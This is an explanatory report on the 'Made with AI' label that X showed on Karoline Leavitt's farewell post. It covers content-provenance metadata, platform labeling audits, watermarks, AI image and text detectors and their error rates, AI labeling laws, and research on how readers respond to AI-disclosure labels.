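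Photographers complained about Meta's "Made with AI" label in 2024. One of them, Peter Yan, asked the head of Instagram why it had appeared on his real photo of Mount Fuji. Yan wrote that he had not used generative AI, only Photoshop "to clean up some spots". PetaPixel found that he had removed a trash bin with a generative tool. Yan had used AI, as the label indicated, but most people would hardly call the photo AI-made.

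heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated* reported that Instagram had practically forced Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, to apply the label to pictures that he had not edited with AI at all. Souza suspected a change in the way Adobe's software saved JPEG files. If he was right, the labels on his pictures were false positives, whereas Yan's problem was the label's wording. The label had apparently gone from Souza's pictures by the time heise online looked.

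Adobe objected to the wording too. Andy Parsons, who runs its content authenticity work, told PetaPixel that platforms should label a picture "made with AI" only if AI had generated all of it. He wanted platforms to let people see the full history of edited photos. Adobe had a commercial interest in this view, since its customers were getting the labels, but the metadata already distinguishes fully generated pictures from edited ones.

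After renaming the label "AI info", Meta began treating content created by AI differently from content modified by AI. According to its help page in April 2026, Meta put the label on content whose metadata showed that AI had created it. If the metadata showed only that AI had modified the content, the post itself carried no label, and readers had to open a menu to find out. Content that people edited with Meta's own AI tools could still get a label automatically.

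Few people are likely to look in that menu. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports over 380 billion views of the "AI info" label on Facebook during 29 days of October 2024 and over 26 million actions such as clicking on it, or roughly one action for every 15,000 views. Meta has made lightly edited photos less likely to look fake, but most readers will never learn that someone edited them.

Under Meta's April rules, a photo of Leavitt retouched with Photoshop's AI tools would probably have had no visible label on Facebook or Instagram. The same file could have led X to label the whole post "Made with AI".

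### How often platforms miss AI images

The best evidence on how well platforms read these records comes from Indicator, the publication run by Silverman and Mantzarlis, who studied Community Notes on Iran war images. Its *AI labels* archive lists two audits of social media platforms, dated 23 October 2025 and 18 March 2026, but neither covered X.

For the October audit, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, just over 30%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labeled only content made with its own AI tools. Parsons told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users.

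The March audit used a new set of more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67% of what Mantzarlis posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. The results depended on the AI tool, the platform and the device he used to upload the file.

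Much of the variation comes from mismatched metadata. IPTC concluded that Instagram seemed to read ordinary photo metadata but not C2PA, while LinkedIn seemed to do the reverse. LinkedIn therefore recognized everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. IPTC advises AI companies to write the source type in both kinds of metadata. Mixed results like X's in the Roboin test would not have been unusual on these platforms.

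Both audits measured how often platforms fail to label AI content, but not how often they label real photos as AI, which is the error that matters most if Leavitt's pictures were genuine. A platform could get a perfect score in either audit by labeling every post. The Indicator figures do show that a missing label is poor evidence that a picture is real.

### Watermarks and image detectors

Platforms can also look for signs of AI in the picture itself. An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes, too small for people to notice, that an AI company's software makes to an image. A matching detector can find the pattern later. Because the watermark is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot that loses the metadata.

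Google's SynthID is the most prominent watermark. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* listed Google as using SynthID and OpenAI as relying on C2PA metadata alone. MWM later reported that OpenAI had added SynthID and had warned that no detection method is perfect and that people can remove the signals.

A watermark can also help recover a lost manifest. Under the C2PA specification, it can contain a reference to a copy of the manifest in an online database. A fingerprint, a code calculated from the picture's general appearance, can serve the same purpose. Unlike a hash, it can still match after somebody resizes or compresses the picture. Both methods work only if a platform searches the database and the manifest is in it.

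Watermarks appear only in images from companies that use them, and people can damage some kinds by compressing a file or adding visual noise. Josh Becker, the California state senator behind the state's AI labeling law, acknowledged this in a statement included in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). He also mentioned spoofing, or faking a marking. A successful spoof could make a real photo look AI-generated.

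Even AI companies' own detection tools are unreliable. Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked for public tools from thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Grok. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported that seven appeared to have none. Only one of the other six companies had a tool that identified every image from its own AI. These companies had an advantage over outsiders because they could design their images to be easy to detect. Indicator published the results on 12 August 2026, the day of Leavitt's farewell.

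General image detectors, such as the Hive software in the Roboin test, look for visual patterns that are more common in AI images than in photos, so they don't need a deliberate mark. Hive's ratings in that test were scores for individual images and don't show how often the detector is right. Finding its error rate would require testing it on many images of known origin, including retouched photos.

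If a platform runs a detector on everything its users post, even a low error rate can lead it to wrongly flag many real pictures, because most uploads on many sites are real. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI images and wrongly flags 1% of real photos. If people upload 10,000 pictures and 200 are AI-generated, it will correctly flag 190 of those and wrongly flag 98 of the 9,800 real ones, so about a third of the flagged pictures will be real.

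If the "other signals" Bier mentioned included watermarks or a detector, the label could have appeared on Leavitt's post even if neither photo had a manifest.

### What the law required on 12 August 2026

Two major AI labeling laws began to apply ten days before Leavitt's post. Both mainly cover companies that make generative AI tools, and neither requires every platform to put a visible label on every AI image.

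Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires AI companies to mark generated content in a form that software can read. According to Make Influence, the rule doesn't specify a technical standard, so companies can use C2PA, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The new requirements began on 2 August 2026, but Indicator reported that companies had until 2 December to make their content detectable. The extra time appears to come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect in July. An AI image without a machine-readable mark on 12 August therefore did not necessarily mean that a company had broken EU law.

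Indicator's March article also listed India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places that had approved rules on AI labels or were about to bring them into effect.

California's AI Transparency Act was already in force. The state passed it in 2024 and delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). It covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and which the public can use in California. State authorities can seek civil penalties, but private individuals cannot sue under the Act.

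Those companies must put a hidden record in the images, video and audio that their systems create. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the record must identify the company, the AI system and its version, and the time of creation or alteration, and include a unique identifier. The companies must also offer a free detection tool and let users add a visible label. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, as published by Public.Law, requires the visible label to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as the technology allows.

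The hidden-record rule does not cover text, so if Leavitt had drafted her statement with a chatbot, the rule would not have required the chatbot's maker to mark the words. If someone had edited one of her photos with AI before August, the rule would not yet have been in force, but the tool could still have written a C2PA manifest.

California lawmakers were also trying to separate AI edits from trivial ones. In June, a bill to revise the Act, SB 1000, listed cropping, resizing, sharpening and changes to brightness, contrast or color as "minor modifications" that a company's detection tool would not have to identify. That version would also have ended the requirement to offer visible labels, which Becker worried might make people assume that every labeled picture was suspect and every unlabeled one was authentic. CalMatters records that SB 1000 became law on 30 September, seven weeks after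 Leavitt's post.

In August, California did not yet require X to show readers any of this information. Large platforms must let users inspect the records starting in January 2027, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office. That source puts the law's start a day earlier than other accounts do. Cameras and other recording devices must write records starting in 2028. If X preserves an image's manifest under the new rules, a reader who sees "Made with AI" under a post with two photos should be able to check which photo prompted the label and what the editing software recorded.

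## Whether the wording of the statement could be tested for AI

Software could, in principle, test the claim that Leavitt "used AI to craft her farewell." Several companies sell AI text detectors, and anyone could have pasted the statement into one. The Daily Beast did not report doing so, and nobody else appears to have published a detector result. That is a little surprising, because such results often make news. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* noted that people had cited one detector, Pangram, as evidence that AI wrote prize-winning fiction, New York Times relationship columns and the Pope's tweets.

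The best detectors now make few mistakes when either a person or a chatbot wrote the entire text. Their results are much harder to interpret when a chatbot polished a person's draft, which is a plausible way for a busy official to use AI.

### How text detectors work

Without metadata, a text detector can only analyze the words, but a statistical watermark can put a signal in them. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually have several good candidates for the next one. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company can make its model favor certain tokens. Readers would not notice, but software that can identify the favored tokens can count them.

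If a watermark favors half of all tokens, a human text of 20 tokens has about a 13% chance of containing 13 or more favored ones. For a human text of 200 tokens, the chance of reaching the same proportion, 130 or more, is below one in 10,000. Every kind of detector has trouble with short texts for much the same reason. A watermark would help test Leavitt's statement only if she had used a chatbot whose maker adds one and lets outsiders check for it.

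Other detectors don't need the AI company's help. A trained classifier learns from a large set of human texts and a matching set of AI texts. Suvanto and colleagues built a simple one whose reasoning people can inspect:

1. It counts how often each word and two-word phrase occurs in the AI texts and in the human texts.
2. It gives each one a starting weight, the AI count minus the human count, divided by the sum of the two. A word with 30 uses in AI texts and 10 in human texts gets +0.5.
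3. It adjusts the weights repeatedly to reduce its errors on the training texts.
4. To judge a new text, it adds up the weights of the words and phrases in it, plus a constant. A total of zero or more means AI.

Totals far from zero are more reliable than totals close to it. A single word rarely decides the result, which is another reason length matters.

Pangram also uses a trained classifier, but its classifier is a neural network, so it is much harder to inspect how it reaches a result. According to Epoch AI, a research group that has tested several detectors, Pangram's makers reduce false positives through "hard-negative mining", in which they find human-written texts that the software wrongly labels as AI and train it on them.

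A third approach measures how predictable the words are. GPTZero, another commercial detector, measures perplexity, which is how improbable the words are according to a language model, and how much this varies across the text. Chatbots tend to produce evenly predictable prose, but so do people when they write to a formula, and very familiar texts are predictable whoever wrote them. Wheeler (2026), in *Pangram is good*, complained that GPTZero had classified the US Constitution as AI-generated. A farewell that thanks the president for an honor is less familiar than the Constitution, but its wording is still fairly predictable.

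### How often they are wrong

Text detectors used to deserve their bad reputation. Indicator cites a 2023 paper that tested 14 of them, not including Pangram, and found them "neither accurate nor reliable".

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human texts written before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. They had four leading AI models write a counterpart to each, then ran everything through three commercial detectors and a free one based on an older language model, RoBERTa. Detectors give each text a score from 0 to 1, and the user chooses a threshold above which to call it AI. At a threshold of 0.5, the results were:

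| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa detector | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

The free detector caught nearly all the AI texts because it flagged nearly every text as AI. A reporter who ran Leavitt's statement through it would almost certainly have got a positive result, whether or not AI wrote it.

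Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of fewer than 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human-written ones as AI, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. Originality.ai gave no score for some passages. The press quoted more than 100 words of Leavitt's statement, so it is longer than these passages. A tester would still need the whole text, because its most quotable lines alone could give a different result.

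Newer tests support the low false positive rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a later version of Pangram on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when any flag was probably an error, and Pangram flagged two. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) used leading general-purpose AI models as detectors, and their false positive rates were also near zero on 9,687 English documents reliably known to be written by people.

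People with the right experience can do this too. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read 300 articles, half of them AI-written, and to judge which were AI-written and explain why. The majority vote of five readers who often used AI for writing was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the AI articles or instructed the AI to make them sound human. Individually, the five were less reliable. One wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles, and another missed about 40% of the AI ones.

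Four other readers, who did not use AI for writing, did little better than chance on the first 60 articles. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Many people who felt sure that a chatbot had or hadn't written Leavitt's post were probably not much better at telling the difference.

### Polished drafts and imitations

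Most of these tests compare a person's own work with text that AI wrote from scratch. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) instead tested human-written research abstracts that a language model had lightly edited. Among abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 38%, but neither flagged any of the unedited originals. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 49%.

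A researcher had written the abstracts before AI changed them, so whether those flags are errors depends on whether the test is meant to detect AI authorship or any use of AI. *Frontier models need only one text* counts any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even in a set of lightly edited texts where the model typically changed 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a certain amount. If Leavitt wrote about her children herself and asked a chatbot to tidy the grammar, the first method could classify the result as AI and the second as human. The headline "Busted Using AI" would be literally accurate, since she had used AI, but most readers would assume she had used it for much more than grammar.

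Some detectors have a "mixed" category for such cases, but it is less reliable than the "AI" category. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays written before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labeled the essays "AI". Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI use. GPTZero's rose only slightly, but it was about ten times as high when less confident verdicts counted as well. A news report on a politician could easily misreport a "mixed" result as "AI".

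Detectors can also miss AI writing that copies a particular person's style. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by 99 published writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI, and Originality.ai flagged 19. All three detectors caught at least 99% of the passages that AI models wrote from a short, basic prompt. Epoch AI then showed the models five passages by one of the writers and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%.

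An aide with access to Leavitt's earlier statements could do the same thing in a minute, perhaps without trying to evade detection. A "human" result for her farewell would therefore be evidence against a simple chatbot draft, but weaker evidence against a careful imitation or a light edit.

### Tests on political writing

None of the tests above used farewell statements by officials. The parliamentary study by Suvanto and colleagues comes closest. They trained their classifier on British ministers' written statements and Swedish parliamentary motions from before ChatGPT, along with AI versions of the same texts. When they ran it on whole documents from the last period before AI chatbots were widely available, it wrongly flagged one British text and one Swedish text. A detector trained on official prose can evidently handle its formulaic style.

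The classifier was more likely to flag human writing by mistake when it judged paragraphs separately. If one flagged paragraph was enough to flag a document, it flagged 2.4% of the British statements from 2021, when practically none could have been AI-written. Testing only the most suspicious paragraph of a statement carries a similar risk.

The most relevant evidence on X posts comes from *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), which used Pangram to test websites, emails and X posts from candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. Pangram works best on more than 100 words of complete sentences. Even after the researchers excluded the shortest X posts, the rest averaged 125 tokens, usually a little under 100 words. The researchers advised caution about the results for X and did not try to classify individual posts with certainty.

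A more convincing test of Leavitt's farewell would also run the same detector on a few hundred resignation and farewell statements that officials published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A flag on hers would be good evidence of AI use if the detector flagged almost none of the older statements, but if it flagged one in twenty, the genre would be a likely explanation.

### What a positive result would mean

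As with image detectors, the meaning of a flag depends on the share of texts that are AI-written. Suppose a text detector also catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and someone runs it on 10,000 official statements. These figures do not describe any particular product.

| | If 20% are AI-written | If 1% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written statements | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,900 | 95 |
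| Human-written statements | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Chance that a flagged statement is AI-written | 96% | 49% |

The same result is strong evidence in the first case and no better than a coin toss in the second. The share of statements that are AI-written matters less when the false positive rate is lower. If the detector wrongly flagged only one human text in 10,000, roughly what Pangram achieved on the old web pages, a flagged statement would have about a 99% chance of being AI-written even if only 1% of all statements were. Nobody has shown that a detector is that accurate on statements like Leavitt's.

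It would help to know how often officials use AI for their statements. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provided the first large-scale estimates, using a statistical method that measures the AI share of a collection of texts without classifying individual documents. It estimated that AI had written or substantially modified almost 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by the third quarter of 2024, up from about 3% in early 2023. For corporate press releases on one distribution service, Newswire, the figure was about 24%. The method also gave a share of 2–3% for corporate releases written before ChatGPT existed, so a small part of these estimates is probably error.

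Government documents seem to contain less AI-generated text. For *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), which Pangram partly funded, Atkinson and O'Bryan ran Pangram's detector on about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese sources. It flagged almost none of the American sources' text from 2021 and an average of 5% from early 2026. It flagged nothing in releases from the White House's science and technology office, but the 2026 sample contained only five of them. Atkinson and O'Bryan warned against confident claims about individual documents because such claims could lead to misleading accusations.

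| Texts | Period | Measure | Rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate press releases (Newswire) | September 2024 | AI share of text | 24% | Liang and colleagues |
| UN press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | AI share of text | 14% | Liang and colleagues |
| US candidates' X posts | 2023–2025 | Texts flagged | 8.2% | Gueorguieva and colleagues |
| US candidates' emails | 2023–2025 | Texts flagged | 3.7% | Gueorguieva and colleagues |
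| Swedish parliamentary motions | 2025–2026 session | Whole texts flagged | 6.5% | Suvanto and colleagues |
| British written statements | Early 2026 | Whole texts flagged | 2.1% | Suvanto and colleagues |
| US government documents | Early 2026 | Average share of document flagged | 5% | Atkinson and O'Bryan |

The studies measured different things, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Some are probably too low, because detectors miss imitations and some edited text. If 2.1% of statements were AI-written, a statement flagged by the illustrative detector would have about a 67% chance of being AI-written. If 24% were, the chance would be about 97%. No study has measured the rate for the White House press office or for personal statements by officials.

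Very few of these writers disclosed using AI. Suvanto and colleagues searched the recent parliamentary texts for the names of chatbots and related terms and found no disclosures. Gueorguieva and colleagues found only one disclosure across all the campaign websites they collected. If Leavitt or an aide switched the label on because of the text, they were unusually open compared with other political writers.

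### Dashes and stock phrases

Readers without a detector often rely on supposed signs of AI, and the em dash (—) is the best known. In *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, Czuma (2026) counted em dashes in 146,239 press releases from members of Congress between 2021 and 2025. He focused on dashes without spaces around them, which are unusual in American press writing because Associated Press style requires the spaces.

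In 2021, before ChatGPT was available, about 13% of the releases contained at least one such dash. The share hardly changed until 2024, then jumped to 25% in 2025. Even if AI caused the whole increase, about half of the 2025 releases with a dash would have had one anyway. AI may not be the only cause, since a new Congress began in January 2025 and brought new staff. Czuma's data also failed one of the quality checks he had set in advance, so he treats the link with AI as exploratory. He says the dash cannot show who wrote any single release.

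Dashes can even suggest that a person wrote the text. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, which used AI models from 2024, the experienced readers associated dashes with human writers because the AI articles tended to avoid them. A rule based on one generation of chatbots may not work for the next.

Vocabulary also misled the readers, though it was the clue they cited most and was often a good one. When the experienced readers mistook a human article for AI, it was often because of a word that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" or "delve". The inexperienced readers were suspicious of any fancy word and of a neutral tone, both common in official statements.

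Leavitt's post has many phrases that could set off such suspicions. Lee quoted her on the "distinct privilege" of speaking for Trump, and The Daily Beast quoted a line about "the most rewarding yet challenging season of my life". A chatbot could easily have written either, but chatbots learned this style from people, who were calling jobs an honor and a privilege in farewell messages long before 2022. Personal details such as her newborn baby don't prove that a person wrote the post either, because anyone can include such details in a prompt.

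### Who drafts an official's statement

Some readers may have doubted that Leavitt wrote the words herself, and they could be right even if no AI was involved. Politicians commonly publish words that other people wrote. The press releases in Czuma's study, for example, carry the names of members of Congress but are written by their staff. A press secretary has a staff too, and an aide could have drafted all or part of the farewell or edited it for tone, which could make it sound generic or unlike the way she speaks.

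Leavitt could also have written the statement without help. PolitiFact's *Karoline Leavitt* lists "presidential writer" among her jobs in Trump's first term, and someone with that background might write smooth, conventional official prose out of habit.

Comparing the farewell with her earlier posts would not easily separate these possibilities, because it would require samples that Leavitt certainly wrote alone, and aides may have worked on her earlier statements too. An AI detector cannot distinguish her from an aide, since either could have written the farewell with or without the chatbot.

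## How readers respond to AI labels

Readers could not check what the "Made with AI" label under Leavitt's post referred to, but it could still change what they thought of her. In experiments, AI labels tend to hurt readers' view of the author more than their view of the message. Readers are slightly less likely to believe a labeled claim and about as likely to be persuaded by a labeled argument, but they trust the author less and find thanks and apologies less sincere. None of the main experiments used X's exact wording or tested a politician's farewell.

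### Belief and persuasion

In 2023, when such labels were still new, Altay and Gilardi showed almost 2,000 Americans 16 headlines each (*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, 2024). Half the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half of them. Adding the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points for a label calling the headline false. The AI label lowered ratings about as much when it was wrongly applied to headlines written by people.

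*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in the post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. The label did not significantly change whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post.

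Other results vary widely. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments on political images in which labels made people think humans had been less involved in creating an image but didn't change how true they thought it was. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports that an "AI-generated" label cut trust in news stories by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether or not the stories were true. Readers in that study were judging AI as a reporter, which may worry people more than AI help with a headline. The Debrief covered a study of science posts in which the label sometimes made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less so.

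People can distrust a source and still be persuaded by its argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about who wrote it. The messages raised support for the policies by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Support differed by only 0.1 points between the AI-label and unlabeled groups, although nearly 95% of the AI-label group believed the label.

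*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (August 2026) found that labeling a chatbot did not detectably change how much it persuaded people. The chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, and almost everyone remembered the label afterward. According to the paper's full title, telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its influence.

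Some earlier experiments seem to contradict this. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI. But those participants rated the arguments, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds.

### Trust in the author

In all 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025), participants had less trust in people and organizations that disclosed using AI at work than in those that did not. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that trust fell by 16% for a professor who used AI for grading and by 20% for graphic designers. Trust also fell among participants who liked technology, but by less.

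The penalty was about the same for voluntary and mandatory disclosure, but it was larger when a third party exposed the AI use. Since X's self-set and automatic labels look alike, readers may think the platform caught an author who volunteered the information. A reporter who draws attention to the label could strengthen that impression.

In a 2026 follow-up, Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, 94 participants imagined working at a warehouse and read a dismissal notice from the managing director to a colleague. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust was 2.38 among those who saw the ChatGPT use and 2.81 among the others, a medium-sized difference. A supplementary experiment confirmed the pattern.

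Participants who saw the ChatGPT notice also found the director's working methods less typical and thought him less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann suggest that seeing the method as unusual prompts the other doubts, though their experiment couldn't establish the order. If they are right, the penalty should shrink as AI drafting becomes normal.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which an AI label didn't change readers' trust in a text's quality but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. But in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that readers gave essays and stories lower quality ratings after disclosure, especially when AI had generated new content.

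### Personal and emotional messages

The passages about Leavitt's children depend on readers believing she meant them. Several experiments have isolated the effect of authorship on messages of this kind by changing only who supposedly wrote them.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional situation and received a reply written by AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Those people found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference was mainly due to replies that expressed shared feelings and care. People who were told that a person had written the reply but suspected that AI had helped also found it less empathic.

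In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated the first study for a class, using a newer AI model and 272 participants. Participants who thought a human had replied gave ratings 0.47 standard deviations higher than those who thought an AI had, compared with 0.34 in the original. With a gap of 0.34, a random person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 60% of the time. Both groups liked the replies, with averages of 8.5 out of 10 for "AI" and 9.2 for "human" in the statistical output, though Zhao's text gives slightly lower figures for both. Zhao did not find a significant effect of suspected AI help, possibly because the sample was smaller.

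Good writing can outweigh the penalty for an AI label. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) compared AI replies with replies written by people, including trained crisis responders. Their 556 participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate even when they knew which were which. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, reports that readers rate AI's wording higher than people's, but rate the same wording lower when they think it came from AI. The participants in the 2025 study were onlookers, like most readers of a public farewell, but they were judging comfort offered to someone else, whereas Leavitt was describing her own feelings.

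One explanation for the penalty is that people value a personal message partly for the effort the sender put into it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, human empathy takes time, attention and emotional energy, and a chatbot uses none of these. By the same reasoning, a handwritten apology would be more convincing than a text message.

*AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) found that people considered an apology less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, when the sender had used AI tools. Admitting it didn't help. But the apology seemed no less authentic when the sender had used only one of the three available tools. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) describes an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which a fictitious company apologized for a data breach. Readers also found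 this apology, a press release, less sincere if the company had generated it with ChatGPT's help.

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested whether readers dislike AI users in general or merely learn less about them from their messages. They asked 119 people how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to send a given message, then divided the "warm" rating by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means the message reveals nothing about the sender's warmth. An apology averaged 0.75 without a label, but 0.50 with the note "parts of this message were written with the help of AI".

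Their second study had 280 participants, who read a message from a friend called John and rated his warmth from 1 to 7:

| John's message | Warmth without the label | Warmth with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem less warm when he thanked or apologized. He seemed slightly warmer when he boasted or blamed others, but those increases could easily be chance. So the label seems to weaken whatever impression a message would otherwise give, which harms only kind messages.

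Leavitt's farewell mixed thanks and regrets about motherhood with praise for the administration and a jab at the media. If the result applies to her post, the label would have hurt readers' response to the personal passages most and made little difference to their response to the combative ones.

Khadpe and colleagues also asked participants why John had used AI. Half the explanations were that he needed help finding the right words, and participants questioned his character in only 9 of 145. His average competence rating fell from 4.70 to 4.09. Similar judgments could be awkward for a press secretary, whose job is largely to find the right words.

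Not every study finds a penalty. In *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), believing that AI had helped with a text message did not significantly change how participants perceived its tone or clarity. Most of them were science and engineering students, and they judged the message, not the sender. Emotional stakes may also matter. *When customers know it's AI* tested replies to complaints about food deliveries and found that people reacted badly to AI's human-like language mainly when the situation was emotionally charged, especially if they knew AI had written the reply.

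### Unlabeled messages get the benefit of the doubt

People rarely know whether a sender used AI. Zhu and Molnar reason that a careful reader would then weigh the two possibilities:

impression = (chance a person wrote it × impression if a person did) + (chance AI wrote it × impression if AI did)

A reader might rate a sender 6 out of 7 for a message she wrote herself and 3 for one that AI wrote. If the reader thinks AI writes a third of such messages and doesn't know who wrote this one, the rating should be 5.

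In an experiment with 647 Americans, people who knew that AI had written an email formed a much worse impression of the sender than people who knew that a person had written it. Those who were told nothing about the author were as positive as those who knew it was a person. They judged the sender as if there were no chance that AI had written the email, although 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Even people who were told that AI might have written the email judged the sender too favorably.

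A second experiment brought the total to over 1,300 people. In a 2026 summary for The Conversation, *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*, Molnar reports that participants called senders who used AI "lazy" and "insincere". Frequent AI users penalized these senders slightly less but were no more suspicious of unlabeled messages. An official who discloses AI help can therefore seem less sincere than a colleague who used just as much without disclosing it.

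### What readers take the label to mean

Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, to find out how readers interpret such labels. They gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated" before asking them to rate the headlines.

| Definition that readers received | Effect of the label on ratings |
|---|---|
| None | Lower |
| AI improved the text's clarity and style | No significant change |
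| AI wrote a first draft from a journalist's sources | No significant change |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | Lower |

Readers given no definition of the label reacted much like those told that AI did everything. When the researchers asked what the label meant, participants agreed most strongly with "AI wrote the whole article".

"Made with AI" may sound milder, since people make things with tools, but no experiment seems to have compared the two phrases. The photographers who objected to Meta's identical label, which Meta later changed, evidently expected people to take it in the stronger sense. Readers who took Leavitt's label the same way would assume that a chatbot had written the entire statement.

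Participants in the headline study did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false", but they did become more doubtful. Wittenberg and colleagues compared it with wordings that warn readers more directly:

| Label on a misleading AI image | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | −0.14 |
| "False" | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead people | −0.28 |
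| Generated using AI, and could mislead people | −0.34 |

The last two rows come from a separate experiment, and the difference between "AI-Generated" and "False" could be due to chance. Labels that mentioned AI were best at explaining how an image was made. But people said every label, including the one that mentioned only AI, helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true. All the images in the study were misleading, so the study doesn't show how the labels affect photos that aren't misleading.

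Saying that a person was involved may not avoid the penalty. The note on John's messages mentioned only "parts" of the text. In the first study of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated advice that supposedly came from a human, an AI or both together. They rated "human + AI" advice 0.26 standard deviations less empathic than human advice, almost exactly the same gap as for AI alone. The definitions in the headline study and the limited tool use in the apology study suggest that naming a small, specific task helps.

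### What labels do to unlabeled posts

If a platform labels some AI content, readers may assume that unlabeled content is genuine. Researchers have found that warnings about false news made unlabeled stories seem more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this "implied truth effect" persisted even after researchers explained the labeling policy to participants.

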